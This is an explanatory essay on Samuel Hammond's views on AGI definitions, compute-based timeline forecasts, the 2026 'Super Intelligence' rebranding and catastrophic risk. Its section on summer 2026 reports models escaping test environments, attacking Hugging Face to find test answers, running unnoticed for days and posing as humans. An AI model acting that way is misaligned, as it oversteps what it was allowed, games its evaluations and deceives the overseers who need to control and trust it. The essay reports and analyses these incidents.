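# Samuel Hammond's views on AGI timelines, superintelligence and existential risk

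## Who is Samuel Hammond, and what does he mean by AGI and superintelligence?

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist in Washington who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on governments and other institutions. He directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank that tries to bring Silicon Valley and Washington closer together. He expects AI to soon match people at most mental work and thinks the results could be catastrophic, but he opposes most of the regulation others propose in response.

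Hammond came to AI from economics and social policy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI)'s biography, he has degrees from Saint Mary's University, Carleton University and George Mason University, and worked for the Government of Canada as an economist specialising in regional development. He was also a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason. Before joining FAI, he directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a centrist Washington think tank where he is still a senior fellow. FAI launched its AI policy programme in April 2023, and by August 2026 he was the programme's director and FAI's chief economist. He remains interested in how government agencies work, and argues that AI will force governments to rebuild their civil service rules, procurement and administrative procedure.

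Many of his essays appear in his newsletter, *Second Best*. His main texts on AI are these:

- *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series on AI and the power of the state.
- *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023), published by FAI on 22 September, his fullest case for expecting human-level AI soon.
- *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), a *Second Best* essay made up of short claims about regulation, open-source models, superintelligence and institutional collapse.
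- *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (20 May 2026), an article in the journal *American Affairs* on China's industrial policy for AI.
- *Time to Take AI Consciousness Seriously* (27 May 2026), in *Second Best*.
- *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (12 August 2026), also in *Second Best*.
- *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2 November 2026), a short post that renames his programme and redefines its subject.

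Two of his long interviews also help explain his vocabulary. He gave one in August 2024 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and the other in 2025 to the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. A chess engine that beats every human at chess is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. Transformative AI is a related idea, defined only by a system's effect on the economy. A system that automates most human mental labour counts as transformative, whatever its internal design.

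Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. It would be much more capable than AGI but might not arrive much later. If AGI can do AI research, it may help build its own successors, and progress could become very fast, a scenario called an intelligence explosion. People who doubt this reasoning often see little need to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical guide to such arguments, covers both in one glossary entry, calls them hypothetical, and warns against treating them as AI's inevitable future.

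Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A small example is a model that learns to fool a test instead of doing the task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Safety advocates argue that misaligned superintelligence poses such a risk because people can usually correct or switch off a weak system with the wrong goals, but might be unable to do either with a system that outthinks them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) puts human extinction from misaligned superintelligence first in its list of dangers, ahead of geopolitical instability and misuse. The argument therefore depends on which systems count as superintelligent, and Hammond's view on that has changed.

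### 2023: AGI as an emulator of people

In *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think*, Hammond began by complaining that "generality" and "human-level intelligence" invite endless philosophical dispute, which is why many forecasters prefer to talk about transformative AI. He found that substitute unsatisfying because a giant look-up table could in principle qualify as transformative, whereas he was excited by the spark of general intelligence in models such as GPT-4.

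Hammond avoided this problem by defining AGI as a system trained to emulate human cognition directly, using the enormous record of text and other data that people have produced. Such an "efficient human emulator" would be general because the people it copies are general, and it would transform the economy because it could do their work. It would therefore meet both definitions, and nobody would have to settle what intelligence is or how the system works inside.

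The word "efficient" matters because an emulator that cost more to run than the salary of the person it replaced would be general but not transformative. And although an efficient emulator would be transformative, transformative AI need not be an emulator, as the look-up table shows. Neither point undermines Hammond's argument, because his claim was about the route the industry was already taking, which was to train ever larger models on human data.

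The definition has a mathematical core. A language model assigns probabilities, *q*, to the next word in a text, while human writing follows some distribution of its own, *p*. Training lowers a quantity called cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first part is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which training cannot reduce. The second part, the divergence between the two distributions, measures how far the model is from the human pattern, and training can shrink it. As it shrinks, a judge needs longer samples to tell the model from a person, and at zero no sample would be long enough. Hammond loosely describes cross-entropy as the number of bits needed to tell two streams of data apart, which taken literally would make a better model easier to spot. He is still right that training on human text pushes a model towards being indistinguishable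 from its human sources. He presented this as a formal version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation.

This makes the arrival of AGI a question of when there will be enough computing power to emulate people faithfully on tasks that require general intelligence. Hammond thought such systems were plausible within the decade and probable within 15 years.

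Hammond's definition of AGI is based on emulation, so it sets the bar at human level, but he did not think progress would stop there. He wrote that engineers were on track to build an artificial neocortex many times larger than biology allows, and the essay's last paragraph mentions the intelligence explosion. His focus in 2023 was still AGI, and the essay does not define a threshold above human level or forecast when AI would cross one.

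### 2024 and 2025: progress on one side, superintelligence on the other

In the *Ninety-five theses*, Hammond distinguished superintelligence from AI progress in general. The sixth part is headed "The AI wave is inevitable, superintelligence isn't", and there he said that superintelligence is a goal some people have chosen for ideological reasons. The August 2024 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* (2024), also has a segment titled "General progress vs superintelligence".

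The split follows naturally from the 2023 definition. If a model learns by imitating human text, then more text and computing power should bring it up to human level, but going further would take some other method of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the theses one by one in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one* (2024), half accepted this. He put the chance that pure scaling of language models would level off in that way at about 75%, but noted that a model able to predict everything humans write would need to be as capable as the most capable human. His most important objection to Hammond's distinction was that a system at the upper end of human ability could probably bootstrap itself higher, in which case general progress leads to superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts it as a creed. Mowshowitz thought superintelligence was extremely hard to avoid, though he agreed that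 people still had much control over its form.

In these years Hammond expected AGI to cause upheaval even without superintelligence. He argued in one thesis that the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning would probably be enough to destabilise most American institutions. Speaking to the Center for Humane Technology in 2025, he called AGI "quite near" and expected it to bring institutional change comparable to earlier changes, but much faster. Up to this point, he consistently treated superintelligence as further off than AGI and still a matter of choice.

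### Autumn 2026: Super Intelligence

Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on 22 September that President Trump wanted official documents to drop the term "artificial intelligence". A week later, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead. The stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older term.

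The order renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI) but kept the definition already in federal law, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording for now. The order also asked for a new legal definition, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one.

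The government's new portal, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies the label retroactively, presenting orders from July and November 2025 as orders on Super Intelligence. When reporters asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, in November whether AI had caused a nationwide grounding of flights, he stopped to correct the term. Hendrix (2026), who recounts the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, suspects it was half a joke. Usage remains inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "SI" and "AI" side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages. She also reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat,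 predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that have reached or come close to superintelligence.

FAI adopted the name on 2 November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond renamed the AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" and signed the post as its director. The post does not mention the executive order, though a postscript compares the change to the Gulf of America and to Twitter's becoming X. Hammond justifies the new name by AI's progress. He writes that chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023, but that frontier models now make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars. He considers "artificial intelligence" too broad a term for these systems because it also covers chess engines and spam filters. He uses Super Intelligence to mean "highly persistent, goal-directed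 agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and that may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain.

Hammond concedes that the underlying design has barely changed, since these systems are still deep neural networks trained on vast amounts of data. He justifies the new name by citing the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large and complex systems show properties that nobody could extrapolate from their parts. Anderson wrote that psychology is not applied biology, and Hammond adds that "Super Intelligence" (SI) policy is not applied AI policy. In his view, lawmakers make a category mistake when they treat it as a continuation of the last decade's disputes over social media algorithms. The analogy supports the idea that scale alone can create new problems, but it doesn't show where the new level begins, so Hammond still has to choose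 the threshold for SI.

His definition and the government's differ sharply. A spam filter makes predictions in pursuit of a human objective, so it is Super Intelligence under the executive order, while for Hammond it is the standard example of what the term should exclude. He says that FAI will avoid conflating "any old algorithm or machine learning model" with frontier systems, and he advises this administration and its successors to do the same. On this point he is closer to Lieu than to the White House. (The post also offers a browser extension that replaces every "AI" on the internet with "SI", spam filters included.)

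### Has superintelligence arrived?

Hammond writes that frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition". His evidence is that they can work in large teams for weeks without tiring, operate arbitrary software tools, exploit security flaws that went unnoticed for decades, and increasingly make new contributions to science. Those abilities meet his own definition, but "any" is too strong. Giella illustrates the usual meaning with a technology executive's description of intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. That meaning is at least as close to common sense, and Hammond implies that current models fall short of it, since he says only that they *may soon* surpass people in every domain. Elsewhere in the post he writes of "true Super Intelligence" and of the prospect that SI will automate its own research, which suggests that he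 still has the older, higher threshold in mind.

When superintelligence arrives therefore depends almost entirely on the definition. Under the executive order's definition, Super Intelligence has existed for decades. Under Hammond's November definition, it arrived sometime between the arithmetic failures of 2023 and the mathematical discoveries of 2026. In the older sense, it is still ahead, and people disagree as much as before about how far away it is. The sentence "superintelligence is here" in FAI's recent work describes the agents now on the market and does not indicate whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

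The new usage also makes his earlier claims harder to interpret. In 2024, "Superintelligence isn't inevitable" was a claim about the future, but under his November 2026 definition it would be about products that companies already sell. The same confusion could affect legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which would cover today's frontier models under Hammond's new definition but systems that nobody has built yet under the older one. The November post does not use the term AGI, on which he based his 2023 forecast, so it is unclear from the post whether he thinks the human emulator he was waiting for has already arrived.

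## How soon does he expect AGI, and how good are his reasons?

Hammond's most exact forecast is still from his September 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, where he called systems able to emulate people on most tasks "plausible this decade and probable within 15 years". Read literally, that means a real chance by the end of 2029 and better than even odds by 2038. He gave no percentages, and "plausible" is too vague to be proved wrong. The forecast can't clearly fail before 2038, so for now his reasoning deserves more scrutiny than his dates.

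He was more concrete a month later in *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He expected systems that could learn a job "in context", meaning from a few examples and without retraining. A system might watch someone's desktop for an hour or two and then take over the work. He thought employers could adopt it with little friction because it would fit into procedures designed for people, and that AGI would probably arrive before the last fax machine was gone.

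### From prediction error to a date

Only one of his arguments yields a date. It starts from the gap between a model's cross-entropy, or loss, and the lowest loss any model could reach on human writing. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used this gap to build a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. Hammond took his numbers from it.

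To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the floor. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits, and a token is a word or part of one.) A perfect judge who starts undecided needs about 2.2 nats of evidence to be 90% sure, which takes about 220 tokens. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a central guess that people need 53 times as much text as a perfect judge. That comes to nearly 12,000 tokens, or about two average scientific papers. Under the method's central assumption, a model that can pass for a scientist over that length is as good at science as a scientist.

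Scaling laws connect the gap to computing power. Epoch used one that DeepMind researchers had estimated by training more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E is its floor, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, but each further improvement requires a larger increase in size than the last. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported the same pattern beyond text, in images, video and mathematical problem solving. According to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the pattern largely explains the investment in data centres, because it gives companies confidence that bigger models will be better.

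Barnett and Besiroglu estimated the training compute needed for a demanding task, writing a scientific manuscript that experts could not tell from a human scientist's. Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The version of the estimate that Hammond cited was around 10^32 FLOP. Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, it gave a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI, with 2029 as the single most likely year. Hammond said that Barnett and Besiroglu personally leaned towards 2029 or 2030.

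He called the compute figure an upper bound because imitation is an inefficient way to learn. Barnett and Besiroglu compare it to learning tennis, where a beginner copies good players but later improves by noticing which shots win. A model rewarded for succeeding at a task might reach human level with far less compute than pure imitation needs. Hammond also expected better data and ideas from neuroscience to help.

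### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not Epoch's model. Hammond's essay gives two growth rates: the compute used to train milestone models was growing 4.2 times a year, and better algorithms were doubling its effect every nine months. A doubling every nine months is about 2.5 times a year, so together they multiply effective compute by

4.2 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 10.6 times a year.

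If GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, effective compute must grow five million times to reach 10^32. At 10.6 times a year, that takes about six and a half years, until autumn 2029, which is in line with the model's most likely year. The starting figure makes little difference. Epoch AI gives only an order of magnitude, 10^25 FLOP, for the largest training run of the time, but starting from exactly 10^25 would add less than four months.

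Multiplying the two rates doesn't count algorithmic progress twice, because Epoch defines the 10^32 threshold as the compute needed with 2023 algorithms and counts later improvements separately.

The example assumes that neither kind of growth ever slows, but Epoch's model limits both. It caps spending on a single training run at a set share of world output, between roughly $16 billion and $1.7 trillion at 2023 output, and algorithmic gains level off as they approach a limit. Simulations in which growth slows before the threshold is within reach get there decades later, which pulls the median well past the most likely year. If combined growth in the example had been only threefold a year from the start, reaching the threshold would have taken 14 years, until 2037.

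Hammond, however, appears to discount the upper bound twice for the same reason. Epoch agrees that its method overstates the requirement, and on 31 July 2023 it changed the interactive model to correct for this. The correction multiplies the number of powers of ten above 10^25 by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32. A commenter on Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* read the uncorrected estimate as peaking near 10^35. Hammond published in September and quoted 10^32, so his figure almost certainly already includes the discount. When he then called the forecast "fundamentally conservative", partly because imitation is inefficient, he was applying the discount again. At the example's growth rates, the discount amounts to about three years.

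### How much weight can the model bear?

The median changes a lot when the guesses behind it change. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 paper by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, started from a median of 2033. Requiring the AI to fool a judge for ten papers' worth of text instead of one moved the median to 2057. Assuming people are only two to five times slower than a perfect judge moved it to 2076. Epoch had taken both inputs from a poll of its own staff and described them as highly speculative.

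Such modest changes matter so much because of the scaling law. With the exponents Epoch uses, the gap above the floor shrinks roughly as compute to the power 0.15. Passing as human for ten times as long means cutting the gap to a tenth, which takes about three million times as much compute before any downward correction.

The result also depends on assumptions about growth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' inputs, and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Most of the difference came from slower expected growth in spending and algorithms. Epoch has since raised both growth rates, and its own page now shows a median of 2029. The same method can give 2029 or 2076 depending on the assumptions, so it is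 useful for seeing which ones matter. Epoch says explicitly that the outputs are not its authors' overall view.

Hammond drew extra confidence from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999, by extrapolating the growth of computing power, that machines would pass the Turing test by about 2029. That prediction has held up well, but others used the same method and got different dates, so picking out the forecaster who came closest makes the method look more precise than it is. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined training compute with algorithmic progress and got a median of 2050.

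More fundamentally, a low loss may not mean human ability at all. One commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a forerunner of the Direct Approach, objected that the fitted floor is only the limit of a particular architecture and training method on particular data, and need not equal the entropy of human text, let alone indicate human-level skill. The fits give this some support. Convergence Analysis reports that when Epoch re-estimated DeepMind's scaling law from data recovered from a published graph, the floor rose from 1.69 to between 1.82 and 1.89. That shift is more than ten times the 0.01 gap in the example above, so nobody could tell from such a curve how close a model is to passing for a scientist.

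Evidence on the step from loss to ability supports Hammond's general outlook more than his chosen method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, found that a simple power law predicts scores on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute, as long as the ratio of data to model size stays fixed. Their direct predictions also held up better than those from the usual two-stage procedure, in which errors compound. Ability therefore seems to be predictable from compute, at least on benchmarks, but predicting it through loss, as the Direct Approach does, may be less reliable.

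A model could also pass the test with invented results, because an expert who reads a paper without repeating the experiment can't tell whether anybody ran it. The assumption that a convincing manuscript amounts to science is much safer for proofs, where the text is the work itself, than for laboratory science.

### The evidence from brains

Hammond's other arguments don't include dates. He uses them to argue that scale is the main barrier to AGI and that no radically new design is needed. His favourite comparison is with chimpanzees, whose DNA is 98.8% the same as ours and whose brains have nearly the same structure but are a third of the size. He calls this clear evidence that scale is the key ingredient of general intelligence. It is some evidence, but elephants have bigger brains than people, and people had modern brains for many thousands of years before they built anything like a rocket.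 Much of the difference was accumulated culture. Language models have an advantage here because they train on the record of human culture.

The genome argument is better. Human DNA can hold at most 725 megabytes, and perhaps 8% of it is functional, which leaves about 58 megabytes to specify the whole body. The brain must therefore grow from fairly simple rules and learn the rest. This limits how complicated those rules can be, but it is little help in estimating how long engineers will need to find a set that works.

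He also cites research showing that a network of five to eight layers can closely approximate a single cortical neuron, and concludes that an artificial neocortex is within reach. But if each neuron does the work of a small deep network, a brain performs far more computation than its neuron count suggests, and copying it at that level of detail would take correspondingly more computing power.

"Universality" is the finding that separately trained networks often arrive at similar internal representations, some of which resemble those in brains. The best evidence comes from vision, where artificial networks and the visual cortex both detect edges first and more complex shapes later. In the essay, Hammond called human-like representations "often virtually inevitable". In the interview, describing himself as a layperson, he claimed only a weak universality, in which the representations may differ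 but can often be translated into one another. The weaker version is easier to defend. His explanation in the essay, that training favours representations that save energy, is shaky. Evolution had to economise on calories, but a training algorithm doesn't take energy use into account. When the interviewer, Gus Docker, raised this difference, Hammond turned to an explanation that doesn't depend on energy, that training tends to prefer simple solutions.

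He goes on to argue that a network that compresses human data well enough will approximate the programs the brain used to produce the data, because if a shorter program existed, "evolution would have found it". This does not follow, because evolution works by small changes to what already exists and can get stuck with a design that is merely good enough. Hammond acknowledges this elsewhere in the essay, where he attributes the brain's mixture of architectures to path dependence. He also notes that no general procedure can compute the shortest program for a set of data. And a short program need not save energy, since it may take far longer to run than a long one. His forecast depends little on this claim, since an AI could do a person's work without running the brain's programs. The mistake matters more for the question of whether AGI will think as people do.

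His cosmic argument is the weakest. Life on Earth appeared early in the history of the universe, after a long series of improbable steps. He infers that hard steps are easier than they look and that AGI is another of them. But observers can only find themselves on a planet where every step succeeded, however unlikely the steps were. An event that is inevitable across trillions of planets and billions of years may also still be very unlikely in one industry in one decade.

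Hammond makes a better case in the interview, where he argues as an economist. In the 1970s and 1980s, Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust resources, while Julian Simon expected high prices to lead people to find new supplies, though he didn't need to know which technology would provide them. Hammond reasons about AI in the same way. He admitted that the architecture might have gaps, especially in autonomy and in learning after training has finished, but thought a gold rush of money and talent would close them within ten years. This argument doesn't give a precise date either, but it explains why he could be confident without knowing how AGI would be built, and it doesn't rely on claims about the brain or the cosmos.

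### From imitation to reinforcement learning

By 2024 he was putting more weight on other ways of training. Part III of his *Ninety-five theses* is titled "AI progress is accelerating, not plateauing". Zvi Mowshowitz gave each of Part III's eight claims a rough probability in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*.

| Hammond's claim, 2024 | Mowshowitz's probability |
|---|---|
| The past 12 months were the slowest for the foreseeable future | 85% |
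| Scaling language models has far to go but won't yield superintelligence alone | 75% |
| Going beyond human reasoning needs methods such as reinforcement learning and self-play | 75% |
| People have dismissed threats from reinforcement learning too early | 40% |
| Future breakthroughs could be fairly discontinuous, especially for agents | 80% |
| AGI may quickly become superhuman, but probably not godlike, because compute is limited | about 70% |
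| Self-improving AI may still become dangerous on existing hardware | 85% |
| Slow take-offs eventually become fast | 95% |

The first claim was easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz, who took "foreseeable" to mean about five years, pointed out that the period had begun with GPT-4 and ended with models only a little better. The pace soon picked up. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* noted that by the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, scores on possibly the hardest mathematics benchmark had risen from 2% to 25% within months. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The third claim therefore looked good within a year, at least as a guide to where progress would come from. Several of the other claims say only that something "may" or "could" happen, and Mowshowitz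 complained that the wording "could be" practically guaranteed a probability of 100%.

Hammond made his most specific prediction on 20 January 2025. Metacast's *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025) quotes him as expecting "very rapid progress" in any field where someone can build a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is right. The programme's summary names mathematics, chemistry and coding as such fields and calls them "essentially solved in the short term", which is a stronger claim than the quotation. He expected slower progress on open-ended problems.

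The reasoning is sound. When answers can be checked automatically, a model can learn from millions of attempts without waiting for a person to grade them. It can also surpass the people whose work it first imitated, which it was unlikely to do through next-word prediction alone. Unlike the 2023 forecast, this one included where AI would advance first, so it could be checked against events quickly.

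### How the forecasts have fared

Results in mathematics have borne him out. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's account, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), came with a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

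Progress has been "very rapid", if anything more so than the phrase suggests, but even mathematics is not yet "essentially solved". Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. Chemistry is a harder test of the prediction, because a computer can check a proof, but somebody often has to run a reaction to find out whether it works.

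These results also bear on the Direct Approach. At the growth rates in the worked example, effective compute would be about 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the threshold for imitating a scientist is several hundred times higher. Physical compute is further behind. Epoch AI projected that only about ten notable models would pass even 10^26 FLOP by 2026. AI still reached research-level mathematics well before the example's date. Hammond was right, at least in mathematics, that the threshold was an upper bound, and the tennis analogy probably explains why. But he had pictured a general emulator whose abilities would rise together as its imitation improved. Progress has been much more uneven, as his own prediction about verifiers implied.

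Hammond's remarks in 2026 are more about acceleration than dates. One segment of *Fasten Your Bot-belts* (Wright, 2026), a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright recorded on 3 August, is titled "Mythos, Astra, and AI's accelerating acceleration", after models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hammond's November post on Super Intelligence names no year.

Other forecasters name specific years, and their forecasts differ widely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35% and 65%. If they are right, Hammond's "probable within 15 years" was much too cautious.

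The researcher Ege Erdil has one of the slower forecasts. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. That median is two years after Hammond's outer date of 2038, but both could be right, because full automation is a higher bar than emulating people on *most* tasks.

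## What does he think could go catastrophically wrong?

Hammond sees two ways AGI could end in disaster, whether it arrives in 2029 or 2038. People could lose control of a system more capable than they are. Liberal democracy could also collapse even if people keep control of every system, because cheap AI changes what individuals, companies and governments can do to each other. He began with the political danger and has written more about it, but by August 2026 he was describing loss of control as a present problem.

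Hammond gives no probability of catastrophe in the *Ninety-five theses*, the first three parts of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) or his November 2026 post on Super Intelligence. Readers have to judge how alarmed he is from his wording, which is often strong but rarely precise.

### Superintelligence as a choice

In Part VI of the theses, Hammond wrote that AI in general would spread whatever anyone did, but that two or three American companies were driving the race to superintelligence and had considerable freedom over what they did next. He thought advanced AI could bring the usual benefits, such as faster science, cures for diseases and working fusion, without anyone building a "unified superintelligence". He suspected the companies' leaders of tolerating more risk than is good for everybody else. He classed the argument that someone else would build superintelligence if they didn't among the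 excuses people make for corporate wrongdoing.

He also wrote that creating a superintelligence is dangerous and destabilising however hard alignment turns out to be. He doesn't explain why, but another of his theses, that creating one directly threatens the sovereign, suggests a reason. Even if alignment were solved, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give whoever commanded it more power than the government of the country it was in. That government would have a motive to seize it, and rival governments would have a motive to attack before it was finished.

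Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought superintelligence would be extremely hard to avoid, agreed about the danger. He accepted that the leading companies had some freedom to choose how they acted in 2024, but asked how long they would keep it as the pressure grew. Events have strengthened his argument. Models from Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot were among those that broke out of test environments in 2026, so restraint by two or three American companies would no longer cover everyone with a capable model.

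In Part IX, Hammond answers people who dismiss all this as science fiction. He argues that any forecast of 2050 that doesn't resemble science fiction is implausible, and that something can sound far-fetched without being physically impossible. He even called Terminator analogies underrated. This rebuts a bad objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect disaster, since plenty of physically possible things never happen.

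The same part describes outcomes that would be terrible even if no one were killed. Hammond expects some AI systems to be conscious, but he thinks human consciousness depends on scale and may not exist in much larger minds. Civilisation could therefore keep expanding while "unconscious replicators" came to dominate it. He also thinks artificial minds are more likely to lower the moral status of people than to gain that status themselves. He leaves open whether AI will be more like the printing press or like photosynthesis, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. If it is more like photosynthesis, political history is a poor guide to what comes next.

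### The summer of 2026

In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (12 August 2026), Hammond wrote that Goethe's 1797 poem "captures the current state of AI alignment". In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. He chops it in half, and then two brooms fetch water twice as fast.

He was responding to a series of incidents in which models under test reached the open internet and acted against real systems. In one, an OpenAI model attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to its test. OpenAI's agents were loose for six days before anyone noticed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented ten cases of unsanctioned actions during its own work.

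Some security experts blamed human carelessness instead. Hamiel, of Kudelski Security, told Science News Explores, in *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, that people had most likely set up the tests wrongly. On this view, models do nothing until somebody gives them tools, access and autonomy. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The newsletter writer Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, noted that the labs broadly favour the alarming interpretation and that cynics treat their admissions as publicity stunts. Publicity is a weak explanation for at least one case, because, according to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it.

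The claim that the models only did as they were told is a weaker objection to Hammond than it seems, because a system can cause harm by following instructions. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice wants a bath filled but tells the broom only to fetch water, and it causes a flood by obeying. A model that breaks into a company to find an answer key is likewise pursuing the goal it was given, by means nobody wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) emphasises that nobody had specifically authorised the actions, and rates three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk.

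Bad setup and misalignment can both be to blame. Hamiel didn't have all the details of the incidents, but OpenAI promised stronger containment, monitoring and access controls, according to Science News Explores, which supports part of his account. Better test environments might have kept the models off the open internet, but they wouldn't change how a model behaves once it has access, as agents in ordinary use often do by design.

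Some of the agents also pretended to be people. Moody describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and posed as its administrator, and agents in the British tests that invented human identities. The fable doesn't cover this, since the broom never pretended to be anyone. The fable is also too gloomy about intervention. The apprentice doubled the problem when he tried to stop the broom, but nothing comparable seems to have happened when people intervened in 2026.

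Hammond had once imagined alignment going better. In Part III of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he sketched a future in which several weakly agentic AIs leak onto the internet between 2024 and 2027, but by 2031 alignment has become easier with scale and the biggest models are "eminently controllable". He offered the scenario as informed speculation, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast, but the leaks look prescient in outline and the optimism about control looks premature.

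### AI that improves itself

The danger of such failures depends partly on how capable the models are, and capability could grow much faster once AI does the research. In the 2023 scenario, data and computing power were still scarce, so AGI didn't cause a sudden leap to superintelligence. When Hammond argued in 2024 that AGI was unlikely to become godlike, he cited both limited compute and the "irreducibility of high dimensional vector spaces". He seems to have meant that some problems have so many interacting variables that even a very intelligent system can't avoid working through the full calculation.

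A simple model shows how such limits can fit with his other 2024 claim, that self-improving AI could still become dangerous on existing hardware. Suppose the pace of research, R, depends equally on research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = √(L × C)

If AI multiplies labour a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, research goes ten times as fast. A decade of progress would then take a year, which is still far slower than an overnight explosion. The result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Extra labour adds nothing if every advance needs a fixed amount of computing power, but the speed-up is much greater if thinking can replace most experiments. Hammond doesn't say how many experiments he thinks it can replace.

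His 2026 statements are more urgent. He and Robert Wright discussed acceleration in August, and in November Hammond wrote that the prospect of AI automating its own research had turned "true Super Intelligence" from speculative futurism into an urgent matter of national readiness. He added that progress was geometric, "with no signs of slowing". He doesn't mention in the November post the bottlenecks he had relied on in 2023 and 2024, so it isn't clear whether he has dropped them or thinks they will slow progress later.

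### X-ray glasses for everyone

Hammond's political argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or misalignment. *AI and Leviathan* opens with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly get cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothes, even in old photographs. A society designed around visible light would stop working, even if nobody broke into anyone's home.

People can't solve the problem by agreeing not to wear them, Hammond argues, because of a prisoner's dilemma. Say that wearing the glasses is worth *b* to the wearer and costs each of the other *n* − 1 people *c* in lost privacy. Whatever the others do, each person gains *b* by putting them on. Once everyone has done so, each is left with

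*b* − (*n* − 1)*c*

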